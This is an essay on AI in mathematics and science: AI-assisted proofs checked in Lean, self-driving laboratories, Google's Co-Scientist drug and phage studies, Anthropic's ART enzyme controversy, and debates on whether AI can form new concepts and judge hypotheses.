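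By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean check will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Experts will need a long time to review so many manuscripts.

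### Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One is a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to turn an infinitely thin needle. Another is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain hard problems. The company released the model's output for both so that experts could start to examine it.

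The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic forces. This Millennium problem asks mathematicians to prove two things: that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the first. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem, but did not claim to fully understand the written proof.

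In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem, called the proof a "very important milestone". Peter Woit of Columbia University disagrees. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official problem excludes "weak existence". A proof of weak existence shows that a series of approximations has some limit, without establishing that the limit has the properties the theory needs. Woit says OpenAI has proved only weak existence. If he is right, Lean has correctly verified a theorem that is weaker than half of the prize problem.

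On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. It says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every complex number at which the function equals zero has a real part of 1/2. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, with a four-page note but no conventional paper.

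The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. Their reasons address most of the weaknesses of formal proofs:

1. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had carefully checked it.
2. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
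3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

Sutherland also found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, but that is not a reason to doubt the proof, because the institute's rules predate machine-checked proofs on this scale. They require a published solution, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

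The proof also settles one of OpenAI's October claims, that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, because this follows immediately from the Riemann hypothesis. The claim is therefore correct even if OpenAI's argument for it is wrong.

### Success rate, selection and cost

If each of the 372 groups answers one of the 4,000 problems, OpenAI's model produced a publishable result for about 9% of them. The true success rate could be higher because OpenAI left out results it considered minor, or lower because some of the proofs may be wrong.

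The rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI chose the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions were too specialised, or too contrary to what experts believed, for anyone at the company to have thought of them. They suspect the model poses problems itself. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's question about this. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve, so that mathematicians can see whether it mostly succeeded on neglected questions.

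Some of the solved problems had not been neglected. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medallist, found 16 problems in the collection that he had worked on for years, according to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*.

The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts took as long, all 4,000 problems took the equivalent of about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per group of results. Even 32 hours is very little compared with the months or years a mathematician may spend on one problem.

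The cost of August's ten results is less clear. OpenAI said that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total, in a statement thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reads the statement as meaning less than $2,000 per problem, and adds that OpenAI did not say how many problems it spent money on without finding a solution. Neither figure includes the cost of developing the model.

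### New methods or old ones?

A proof can be correct and still use only familiar ideas. The Yang–Mills result builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten thinks "ten Balabans" would have finished the work by the 1990s. AI seems to have supplied a huge amount of skilled labour for a programme that one person could not complete. Witten knows of no such groundwork for the mass gap problem, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

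The Riemann hypothesis is a better test of originality. Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says that Alpöge's proof is so long and rough that no one can yet tell whether it contains either.

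By Alpöge's account, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that one of these was the right length for a long chain of theta lifts, which transfer information between different kinds of mathematical object. Alpöge admits that he has not yet mastered some of the mathematics. So the proof is evidence that a model can contribute ideas to a great theorem, but not that it could have proved this one alone.

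### Is AI better than mathematicians?

Michael Douglas of Harvard University says the October release began "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics. The speed of progress has surprised people who follow it closely. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong records gave a 10% probability that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

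Other mathematicians object that a proof nobody can follow does only part of a mathematician's job. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. The Association for Human Mathematics described the release as a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The quality varies, and Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the manuscripts he looked at cited other people's work better.

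These objections concern explanation, so they do not refute the claim that AI is better at finding proofs. But open problems are a biased test of that claim. Mathematicians score zero on them by definition, because a problem is no longer open once someone solves it. A model that solves 9% looks superhuman, even if in the same months mathematicians proved many other theorems that the model could not have proved. First Proof removes this bias by using problems that people have solved but whose solutions are not yet published. Its results in February favoured the mathematicians, but AI's run of major proofs began only in May, with the unit distance conjecture. A larger version with the models of late 2026 would be the most informative test.

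On current evidence, AI can find proofs that leading specialists tried and failed to find, across many areas of mathematics and faster than any person could. That justifies calling it superhuman at some of the hardest work in mathematics, but not yet at the field as a whole. An unaided person may have been able to prove even the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, and they are still checking it.

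## Laboratory and field sciences, where experiments are needed

In a laboratory, a wrong idea usually takes as long to test as a right one, whereas a proof assistant can reject a bad proof quickly. To look for drugs that prevent liver scarring, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, turned human stem cells into tiny pieces of liver tissue called organoids. They put the cells into wells on day 10, and on day 13 they added a chemical that causes scarring, with or without a drug. They then measured the scarring at intervals, in some cases until day 31.

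Measurements are also noisy. Suppose repeated runs of a reaction give yields with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and a chemist wants to know whether a new catalyst adds 2 points. With *n* runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is 4 × √(2/*n*). Four runs of each give a standard error of 2.8 points, which is larger than the effect. Reducing the error to 1 point takes 32 runs of each.

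A negative result may mean that the hypothesis is false or that the experiment went wrong. For example, a hypothesis might have a 50% chance of being true before it is tested. If it is true, the experiment confirms it only 70% of the time, because the procedure or the instrument sometimes fails. If it is false, the experiment still gives a positive result 5% of the time. After one negative result, the hypothesis has a 24% chance of being true, and after a second, 9%. The 9% figure assumes that the two experiments fail independently. If the same badly calibrated instrument produced both results, the second adds very little evidence. King therefore wants other laboratories to reproduce the results of robotic laboratories. He also says that one ability AI scientists still need is telling a failed theory from a failed experiment.

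Written protocols leave out much of what experienced technicians know, such as how to tell when a cell culture looks unhealthy, so a model that learns from papers will probably miss it. Mistakes can also be irreversible when a specimen is unique. If a robot dissolves the only sample of a meteorite, the investigation is over, whereas a program that writes a thousand bad proofs wastes only computing time.

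### Self-driving laboratories

King describes the work of a self-driving laboratory as a repeating cycle, which looks like this for a chemist who wants the highest yield from a reaction:

1. **Predict.** A statistical model estimates the yield of each untested recipe from the results so far, and how uncertain each estimate is.
2. **Select.** An algorithm picks the next recipe to try.
3. **Run.** Software translates the recipe into commands, and robots mix and heat the chemicals.
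4. **Measure.** An instrument analyses the product, and software calculates the yield.
5. **Update.** The system adds the result to its data, refits the model and starts again.

The second step has to balance recipes with high predicted yields against recipes whose yields are uncertain. One simple rule is to add the uncertainty to the predicted yield and try the recipe with the highest total. If recipe A has a predicted yield of 70% with an uncertainty of 2 points, its total is 72. Recipe B, at 60% with an uncertainty of 15 points, has a total of 75, so the laboratory tries B. If B yields only 50%, the model lowers its estimates for B and similar recipes, and the laboratory may try A next.

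This matters because the number of possible recipes grows quickly with the number of settings. Five settings with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations, and a laboratory running 50 a day would need about five and a half years to try them all.

The method suits tasks in which a robot can vary a few settings and get a numerical result fairly quickly. King's examples include A-Lab, which makes inorganic materials, and SAMPLE, which designs, builds and tests proteins. Other systems pump chemicals through tubes and adjust the conditions to improve the yield and the prospects for larger-scale production. Fast-Cat looks for the best compromises between measures of a catalyst's performance, where improving one measure would make another worse.

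Such a laboratory fits level 3 on King's scale of autonomy, because people still set its limits. SAMPLE, for example, can search only the possibilities its designers defined. Many newer laboratories use language models to operate their software. People then don't have to program each task, but the models' errors are more dangerous than they would be in text, because a wrong command can break an instrument or cause an accident.

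Speed alone does not show that the machine chooses experiments well. A robot that runs 50 experiments a day will often get further than a chemist who runs five, even if it picks them at random. To compare the quality of their choices, researchers would have to give both the same number of experiments. The liver study included a very small comparison of this kind, with an AI system that proposed hypotheses and people who did the laboratory work.

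### How Co-Scientist ranks its ideas

That system was Google's Co-Scientist. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and several agents, all based on Google's Gemini model, produce a ranked list of proposals. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) groups their work into three phases:

1. **Generate.** One agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses. Another groups similar ones together, so that the system does not keep exploring the same idea.
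2. **Debate.** A reviewing agent looks for errors and checks whether each hypothesis is new. A ranking agent then sets the hypotheses against each other in pairs.
3. **Evolve.** One agent combines, simplifies or rewrites the best hypotheses, which then re-enter the tournament. Another looks for recurring criticisms and passes them on to the other agents.

A supervisor agent decides how often to run the other agents and when to stop. According to *Science Research Proposals Made to Order*, the reviewing agent first discards obviously bad proposals without searching the web, then compares the rest with published work. It also writes out how a proposed experiment might turn out, but this is a thought experiment and produces no new data.

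The tournament uses Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. In the standard version, a player rated *A* should beat a player rated *B* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

A hypothesis rated 1,400 should therefore beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. If it wins, the ratings hardly change, but if it loses, its rating falls a lot and the other hypothesis's rating rises by the same amount. After many comparisons, the hypotheses that keep winning end up with the highest ratings.

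The weakness is that a language model, Gemini, picks the winners, so the ratings depend on its judgment rather than on an objective result like checkmate in chess. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) provides some evidence that the ratings track correctness, since higher-rated answers to GPQA Diamond questions were more often correct. But those questions have known answers. On 15 open research problems, Co-Scientist's ratings of its own proposals eventually exceeded its ratings of experts' best guesses, which is little evidence of who was right because the system was rating its own work. Human experts also assessed the proposals for 11 of the problems and preferred them to those of other AI models.

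### What happened in the laboratory

Google and its partners tested Co-Scientist on three biomedical problems, and the full study appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. In the first, Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Google's researchers showed the system's 30 highest-ranked proposals to experts, who chose five to test. Three of the five drugs killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

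That is a good success rate, but the experts contributed to it by rejecting 25 proposals. Nobody tested a set of drugs that experts had chosen without AI. Many substances kill cancer cells in a dish and later fail in patients. Natarajan and colleagues say the treatments would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment, according to Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026).

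The liver study did include a human comparison. Guan and colleagues asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes contribute to scarring. These chemical changes affect which genes are active without altering the DNA sequence. The system suggested blocking three kinds of protein: HDACs, BRD4 and DNMT1. One of the researchers, Gary Peltz, read the literature and chose two other targets, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

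In the organoids, drugs for two of Co-Scientist's three targets prevented scarring without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs blocks HDACs and the other three block BRD4. The drug for the third target, DNMT1, was toxic and did not reduce scarring, and neither did the drugs for Peltz's two targets. The HDAC drug, vorinostat, is already approved in the United States as a cancer treatment, which could shorten the path to a clinical trial.

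This is the most direct evidence that Co-Scientist can choose experiments better than an expert, but it is very weak. If two of the five targets were bound to work and the targets had been divided at random, both would have been among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. Co-Scientist was also compared with only one scientist. Months before the paper appeared, Gottweis and Natarajan had written that all the treatments Co-Scientist suggested showed promising activity, which does not fit the result for DNMT1.

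People also had to build a better test for drugs against liver scarring before any hypothesis, whether from a person or an AI, was worth trying. Guan and colleagues say that the main barrier to finding such drugs has been poor models of the disease. Animals scar differently from people, and earlier cell cultures lacked some of the relevant cells.

The third problem came from research on antibiotic resistance. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have a shell containing their DNA and a tail that attaches to certain bacteria. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, make their own shells but no tails, yet closely related cf-PICIs turn up in many bacterial species. He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) found by experiment that cf-PICIs use tails from phages that infect unrelated species, which lets them enter new hosts.

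Before this result was public, Co-Scientist was asked to explain the same puzzle and proposed that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of many different phages. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, chose a solved problem because validating a new hypothesis can take decades. José Penadés, who co-led the experiments, told Imperial College London in *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the system arrived at the same hypothesis his team had reached through years of work.

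The team's years of work included the experiments, however, and without them Co-Scientist's answer would have remained a guess. Co-Scientist also had a useful clue in a 2023 paper by Penadés and his colleagues on how these elements steal phage tails, although they then thought the tails came only from phages infecting the same cell. Penadés said that everything the system needed was already in print, in different places. Connecting it was still an achievement, of the same kind as Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome.

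| Test | What people chose | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs for leukaemia | 5 of the 30 top proposals | 3 killed leukaemia cells | None |
| Targets for liver scarring | The focus on epigenomics, and 3 of the 15 top proposals | 2 prevented scarring in organoids | Neither of a scientist's 2 targets worked |
| Spread of cf-PICIs | A question they had already answered | Matched their unpublished finding | The team's own experiments |

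*Nature* published a paper on a second system, Robin, on the same day. Robin, built by FutureHouse, which also built PaperQA2, goes further than the first system by analysing the results of some kinds of experiment and using them to revise its hypotheses. It suggested treating dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness, with a drug that nobody had proposed for the condition. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) points out that both groups presented only biological data and mostly simple hypotheses, of the form "this drug will work for that disease". Both systems ran on language models that were more than a year old by then, so current models may do better.

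### Anthropic's enzyme claim

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in phages. It involves a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists had told Claude to search an enormous database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of these enzymes. The search went as follows:

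1. About 950 agents spent 21 hours on the data, which contained more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, and picked out 3,500.
2. Claude narrowed these down to the 20 most promising.
3. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase.
4. Anthropic's scientists carried out laboratory experiments on the system.

The company named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted for editing genes. Dario Amodei wrote that ART might be a new mechanism for gene editing, but nobody has shown that it is. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results interesting but preliminary, and said they do not demonstrate gene editing or explain what is happening.

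A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes and their associated molecules for four years. They had not published their findings, but they had used Claude for about three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and he says they shared key findings with it in the process. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he raises the possibility that Anthropic used this information to train later models.

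Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work. It adds that Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and that the company claimed to have discovered only the pattern beside it. Mestre says his group had also found that pattern, more than a year earlier.

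Claude deserves credit for a fast search that singled out something specialists consider worth studying. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for such an analysis. If all 950 agents ran for the full 21 hours, they used about 20,000 agent-hours.

Claude also deserves credit for an independent discovery only if its training included nothing from Copenhagen. Anthropic could let outsiders repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group found the pattern. A success would show that Claude did not need the group's work, though a failure would prove little because an older model would be weaker. Anthropic's report also omits the exact prompts, so it is hard to tell how much the company's scientists steered the search.

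If the search was independent, ART is a rediscovery, much like Co-Scientist's explanation of cf-PICIs. That would be impressive, but it would not mean that Claude did four years of research in 21 hours. The Copenhagen group was studying the whole system, while Anthropic has found a pattern and does not yet know what the pattern does. Mestre says his group was first, and other scientists can check this once both sides have published their data.

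### Designs that surprised experts

An unexpected proposal from a machine may be a discovery or a mistake, and experts cannot always tell which. When AlphaGo played its most famous move against Lee Sedol in 2016, some Go players thought its human operator had made an error. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 such surprises, some from science.

Dharna and colleagues take one of their cases from quantum optics, where experiments send single photons through an arrangement of crystals, mirrors and other parts. A program can combine these parts in many ways, calculate what each arrangement would do and keep the ones that produce the desired quantum state. Dharna and colleagues say that researchers dismissed some computer-designed experiments as impossible, but that later work validated them. They cite a 2017 paper by the physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues, which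 describes a way of entangling photons by lining up their paths so that nobody can tell which crystal they came from.

The program found an overlooked consequence of equations that physicists already trusted, so it did not need new physics. An optics laboratory can also test such a design on a table, and a failed attempt does little harm.

In a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, magnets confine a ring of plasma hot enough to damage the walls. In 2022, Google DeepMind and Swiss physicists reported that they had trained an AI controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator, then used it to operate the 19 magnetic coils of a real tokamak. It held the plasma in several shapes, including an unusual one with two separate droplets.

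The simulator let the controller make its early mistakes safely, but a controller that had learned to exploit an error in the simulator could fail on the real machine. Dharna and colleagues list fusion control both as a success of reinforcement learning and as an application where a badly specified goal would be alarming. They chose cases that were surprising, so their collection cannot show how often a strange design turns out to be right.

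### Sciences that mostly observe

Astronomers and epidemiologists depend largely on observational data, because they cannot rerun a supernova or start an epidemic to test a theory. Such data often contain selection effects, meaning that the way people collect the data makes some cases more likely to appear than others.

Suppose two kinds of star are equally common and spread evenly through space, but one is 100 times as bright as the other. Apparent brightness falls with the square of distance, so a telescope can detect the bright kind ten times as far away. That means it covers 1,000 times the volume for bright stars, and its catalogue will contain 1,000 of them for every faint one. An AI system that treated the catalogue as a representative sample would conclude that faint stars are rare.

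In ecology and epidemiology, too, the recorded numbers depend on how the data were collected. If twice as many volunteers look for a bird, sightings may double even though the number of birds hasn't changed. If an epidemic infects 100,000 people and kills 500, the death rate is 0.5%. But if hospitals test only the 5,000 sickest people, including everyone who dies, the recorded rate is 10%.

Correcting these errors requires finding out how the data came about, for example how faint an object the telescope can detect, and adjusting for it. More data of the same kind or faster analysis will not correct them. A million extra stars from the same telescope would give the same false ratio with greater apparent precision. King argues that a statistical analysis can be mathematically correct and still answer the wrong question. He wants AI scientists to have explicit records of what the data mean,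 how people obtained the measurements and what they assumed.

A general model may be good at this where records exist, because it can read the manuals and survey reports that a busy scientist skips. If nobody recorded where the volunteers walked, the model has to estimate their routes or researchers have to make new observations. Researchers could also test the model by having it predict what a new telescope will observe, just as ERA would have to forecast hospital admissions in advance, but they would have to wait for the results.

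### What "superhuman" could mean here

In King's judgment, no AI system yet matches a first-rate scientist in breadth, depth and independence. Co-Scientist also cannot run experiments, but it could still become superhuman in a narrower sense by choosing better experiments than specialists do. To test this, people would run the experiments chosen by Co-Scientist and by specialists without knowing who had chosen which. Both sides would have the same budget and equipment, and the side that reached more correct conclusions would win.

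A second possibility is to compare teams of biologists who use an AI system with equally good teams who don't. If the teams with AI consistently did better, the system would be valuable even if it did badly alone. But this would not show that the system is superhuman, since the biologists might be supplying the judgment it lacks, as the experts may have done when they chose five leukaemia drugs from 30.

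Outperforming experts in the strongest sense would require the machine to do the whole job, including the judgments about samples and instruments that DeBardeleben describes. Human technicians could still move the samples, following the machine's instructions. If they also had to make those judgments, the expert performance would be partly theirs.

Even the narrowest of these claims would take far more experiments to prove than the liver study's comparison of three hypotheses with two. If 60% of the machine's hypotheses held up in the laboratory, compared with 40% of the experts', researchers would need to test about 95 from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

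## Choosing questions and forming new concepts

In almost every project described so far, people chose the question. Scientists gave Co-Scientist its three problems, and Anthropic's biologists told Claude which enzymes to look for. Some researchers think people will keep choosing the questions even if machines take over the rest of science. Jimenez and colleagues make the strongest case for this, though some of them built Denario and they accept that AI can do much of what scientists do now.

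They borrow the term "adjacent possible" from a 2000 book by the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. In chemistry, the adjacent possible of a mixture is every molecule that is not in it yet but that a single reaction could produce. In science, it is everything that existing knowledge already makes thinkable, such as applying a known statistical method to a new dataset. The argument goes as follows:

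1. AI is very good at exploring the adjacent possible, because it can extend and combine existing ideas on a huge scale.
2. Most research, perhaps the overwhelming majority of papers, is exploration of this kind.
3. The greatest advances, such as Newton's, Maxwell's and Einstein's, took imaginative leaps that opened up new possibilities.
4. Human scientists at their best can make such leaps. They can also reframe a problem, notice that nobody has asked the important question, and judge which results matter.
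5. People will therefore remain essential even if machines do most of today's research.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that machines will stay unable to do what step 4 describes. Jimenez and colleagues offer little support for this premise. They say human creativity comes from sustained attention, frustration and awe, but even if that is how people get new ideas, there may be other ways to get them.

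Kauffman's own concept, the adjacent possible, makes the missing premise harder to defend, because each step changes what is possible next. Once a reaction produces a new molecule, that molecule can take part in further reactions. A system that took a thousand small steps, each starting where the last one ended, could end up far from where it began. The argument therefore depends on whether a machine's small steps accumulate.

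### Do small steps add up?

In *Graph-Native Reinforcement Learning Enables Traceable Scientific Hypothesis Generation through Conceptual Recombination*, Pal, Sourav and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer materials science questions by building a graph whose points are concepts and whose lines are the relationships between them. They then let the graph keep growing, for as many as 2,000 iterations according to DeBardeleben. After a few hundred iterations, new concepts no longer took the graph farther from its starting point, although the number of concepts kept rising and the system kept finding links between distant ones.

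The missing premise predicts this result, but the evidence comes from one family of models in one field, with no human comparison. A group of materials scientists who talked for months without doing an experiment might also start repeating their ideas. DeBardeleben concludes that at some point a fresh start or an empirical test may be worth more than another iteration. Experiments can produce results that no existing idea suggested, as the discovery of X-rays did. Similarity of meaning is also an imperfect guide to originality. Special relativity was a radical change, but Einstein could explain it with familiar words such as "time" and "length".

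King's older reason for doubt is that nobody has worked out how a machine can change the language it uses to represent the world and invent concepts its designers did not specify. That language limits what the machine can discover. For example, a program whose hypotheses are all equations relating distance to time cannot produce the hypothesis that light consists of particles. Douglas Lenat worked on this problem in the 1970s and early 1980s with AM and EURISKO, programs he designed to generate new concepts, rules of thumb and conjectures, but King says it is still unsolved.

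King's survey also contains a partial exception. Choosing the right coordinates can make the motion of a physical system simpler to describe. For example, the looping paths of the planets seen from Earth become simple ellipses when measured from the Sun. In 2019, Champion and colleagues combined a neural network that learns suitable coordinates with a method that finds a simple equation in them. The machine found a new way to represent the data, but people had decided in advance that it should look for a short equation.

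### What would count as a new concept?

"Leap" is too vague a word to settle the matter. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, offer a definition that a researcher could test. A new concept *c* is useful for a group of problems if it meets two conditions:

1. It repays its cost. If *L*(*c*) is the length of its definition, *L*(*f*) the length of the shortest solution to problem *f* without it, and *L′*(*f*) the length with it, then *L*(*c*) + Σ*L′*(*f*) < Σ*L*(*f*).
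2. It makes some problems solvable that were previously out of reach within the same search budget.

Suppose ten problems each take 30 lines to solve, and a concept that takes 40 lines to define shortens each solution to 12. The total falls from 300 lines to 160, so the concept is worth having. With only two problems, it would rise from 60 to 64. (Cao and Yang give unsolvable problems an infinite length, so a concept that makes all of them solvable passes the first condition automatically. That condition is only informative for problems that were already solvable.)

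Cao and Yang think current AI mostly gets its concepts from its training data, and they call the difficulty of inventing new ones the "vocabulary gap". They mention a program called DreamCoder as a limited exception. It solves programming tasks, turns recurring fragments of code into reusable functions, and uses those to solve further tasks. But people supply the programming language, the tasks and the test of success.

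The "verifier gap" may be the more serious obstacle. A system could invent a good concept and then discard it, because the concept's value appears only in later problems, some of which nobody can state without it. In the example above, a system that judged the concept after two problems would have discarded it. Entropy and the gene did not become important by raising a score that scientists were already using. This is a difficulty for reinforcement learning, which needs a reward to learn from.

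People also find it hard to foresee a new concept's value. Cao and Yang say that science partly gets around this by having many curious researchers pursue directions that do not look best at the time, so that the community later finds out which concepts were fruitful. A varied population of AI systems might work in the same way, although Jimenez and colleagues warn that systems trained on the same texts may converge on the same methods.

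### Surprising results and rare ones

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture shows that a machine can surprise experts. King describes it as an unexpected connection between points on a plane and deep results in algebraic number theory. A defender of the adjacent possible can reply that the model only combined two existing subjects, but that also describes some of the best human mathematics, such as Frey's link between Fermat's Last Theorem and elliptic curves. If the adjacent possible includes such work, the argument leaves less that only people can do.

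Jimenez and colleagues accept that what it does reserve is very rare. This rarity makes AI's record hard to interpret. Suppose that one human paper in 100,000 introduces a concept on the scale of entropy. An AI system exactly as good as people would have a 99% chance of producing no such paper in its first 1,000, and would need to write about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of producing at least one.

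*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) proposes a direct test, which is to give an AI all the scientific data available up to 1905 and see whether it can discover special relativity. Success would be astonishing, but failure would show little, because nearly every physicist alive in 1905 would have failed too. The test would also be hard to run fairly, because a single later document in the training data could give away the answer, and pointing the system at the right problem would be a large hint.

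The paper objects that language models recombine what they have learned, whereas relativity required abandoning the existing framework. I think this contrast is less clear than it looks.

Einstein combined two principles that physicists already knew: the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion, and the speed of light does not depend on the motion of its source. He reconciled them by giving up the old assumption that time is the same for everyone.

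Cao and Yang's definition suggests a test that ordinary experts could pass. Researchers would give people and AI systems a set of problems in an invented subject and ask each to define new concepts. They would then count how many further problems a new solver could solve with those concepts. The results would provide an expert baseline for forming concepts, but only small ones.

### How a system ranks hypotheses

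A system that never invents a concept still has to decide which ideas to pursue. DeBardeleben lists four criteria:

- **Plausibility:** how likely the hypothesis is to be true, given the existing evidence.
- **Novelty:** how far it differs from what scientists have already proposed.
- **Feasibility:** whether the available people, money and instruments can test it.
- **Expected information:** how much the result would reduce uncertainty.

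These criteria can disagree. Suppose a chemist thinks hypothesis A has a 95% chance of being true and hypothesis B a 50% chance, and that one experiment would settle either. Plausibility favours A. The expected information from a decisive test of a hypothesis with probability *p* is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This gives 0.29 bits for A and 1 bit for B, so testing B is expected to provide more information, because the chemist already knows roughly how the test of A will turn out. But if testing A takes one week and testing B takes five, A provides more information per week (0.29 bits against 0.20). The ranking therefore depends on whether the system maximises expected information per experiment or per week.

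Ranking hypotheses one at a time can also hide an assumption they all share. If ten projects each have a 60% chance of success and are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about 0.01%. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all ten fail is at least 40%. DeBardeleben therefore wants laboratories to reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of their work.

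The system must also decide when to change direction. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) measures this in attempts at mathematical proofs. A language model divides the record of an attempt into steps and groups them by approach, and the score is the share of moves that stay with the same approach. A high score could reflect either persistence or stubbornness. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested dropped reasonable hypotheses too soon, but one also settled on a method too early. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) proposes that agents learn from the record of their own investigations which directions deserve more effort.

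### How well models judge hypotheses

O'Neill, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Sparks of Science*, trained two small Llama models on about 5,500 examples from computer science papers. Each example paired a conventional assumption with the idea that challenged it. The models then made proposals for 50 new problems, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared them in pairs. Claude judged the trained models' proposals more feasible than those of the untrained versions in 74–86% of comparisons, but less novel in 54–86%. It preferred hypotheses from human papers to the models' proposals in 80–90% of comparisons.

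The loss of novelty may be due more to the language model that judged the hypotheses than to the hypotheses themselves. One member of the team also compared 20 pairs without knowing their source, and found one trained model's hypotheses more novel than those of its untrained version in 95% of cases, and the other's slightly more novel (48% against 43%). One reader's judgments of 20 pairs cannot settle the question, but they are a reason not to rely on a language model to judge novelty.

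Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, tested whether models could pick out a paper's published hypothesis from among 15 incorrect alternatives, using 1,323 papers from 12 disciplines. GPT-5 read all 16 hypotheses for each paper and ranked its top five. It put the published one first in only 16.6% of cases, compared with the 6.25% expected from guessing.

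With seven smaller models, the researchers calculated how likely the wording of each hypothesis was under each model, given the background and the research question, and chose the hypothesis with the best score instead of asking the model for an opinion. This worked 33.0% of the time on average. The best combination of model and scoring method reached 53.1%, but the researchers picked it out of 14 after seeing the results, so that figure probably overstates what the method can do.

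Memorisation is unlikely to explain the best results, because those models' training data ended before the papers appeared. Good writing might explain some of them, since experts wrote the real hypotheses, which may read more fluently than the alternatives. The scoring is also a little unfair to GPT-5, because it treated every hypothesis outside the model's top five as tied and gave the published one a fixed low rank if it was among them. Scored this way, the published hypothesis beat an alternative in only 37.4% of one-to-one comparisons, which looks worse than guessing, but GPT-5 placed it in the top five in 41.7% of cases, compared with 31% by chance.

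### Predicting what will prove fruitful

The right answer in that test is the hypothesis that researchers published, which may not be the one that leads to the most important work. Rajwal and colleagues plan to compare models with experts' rankings of unpublished hypotheses. This would remove the problem of known answers, but it would measure agreement with experts, who can also be wrong about which hypotheses will be fruitful.

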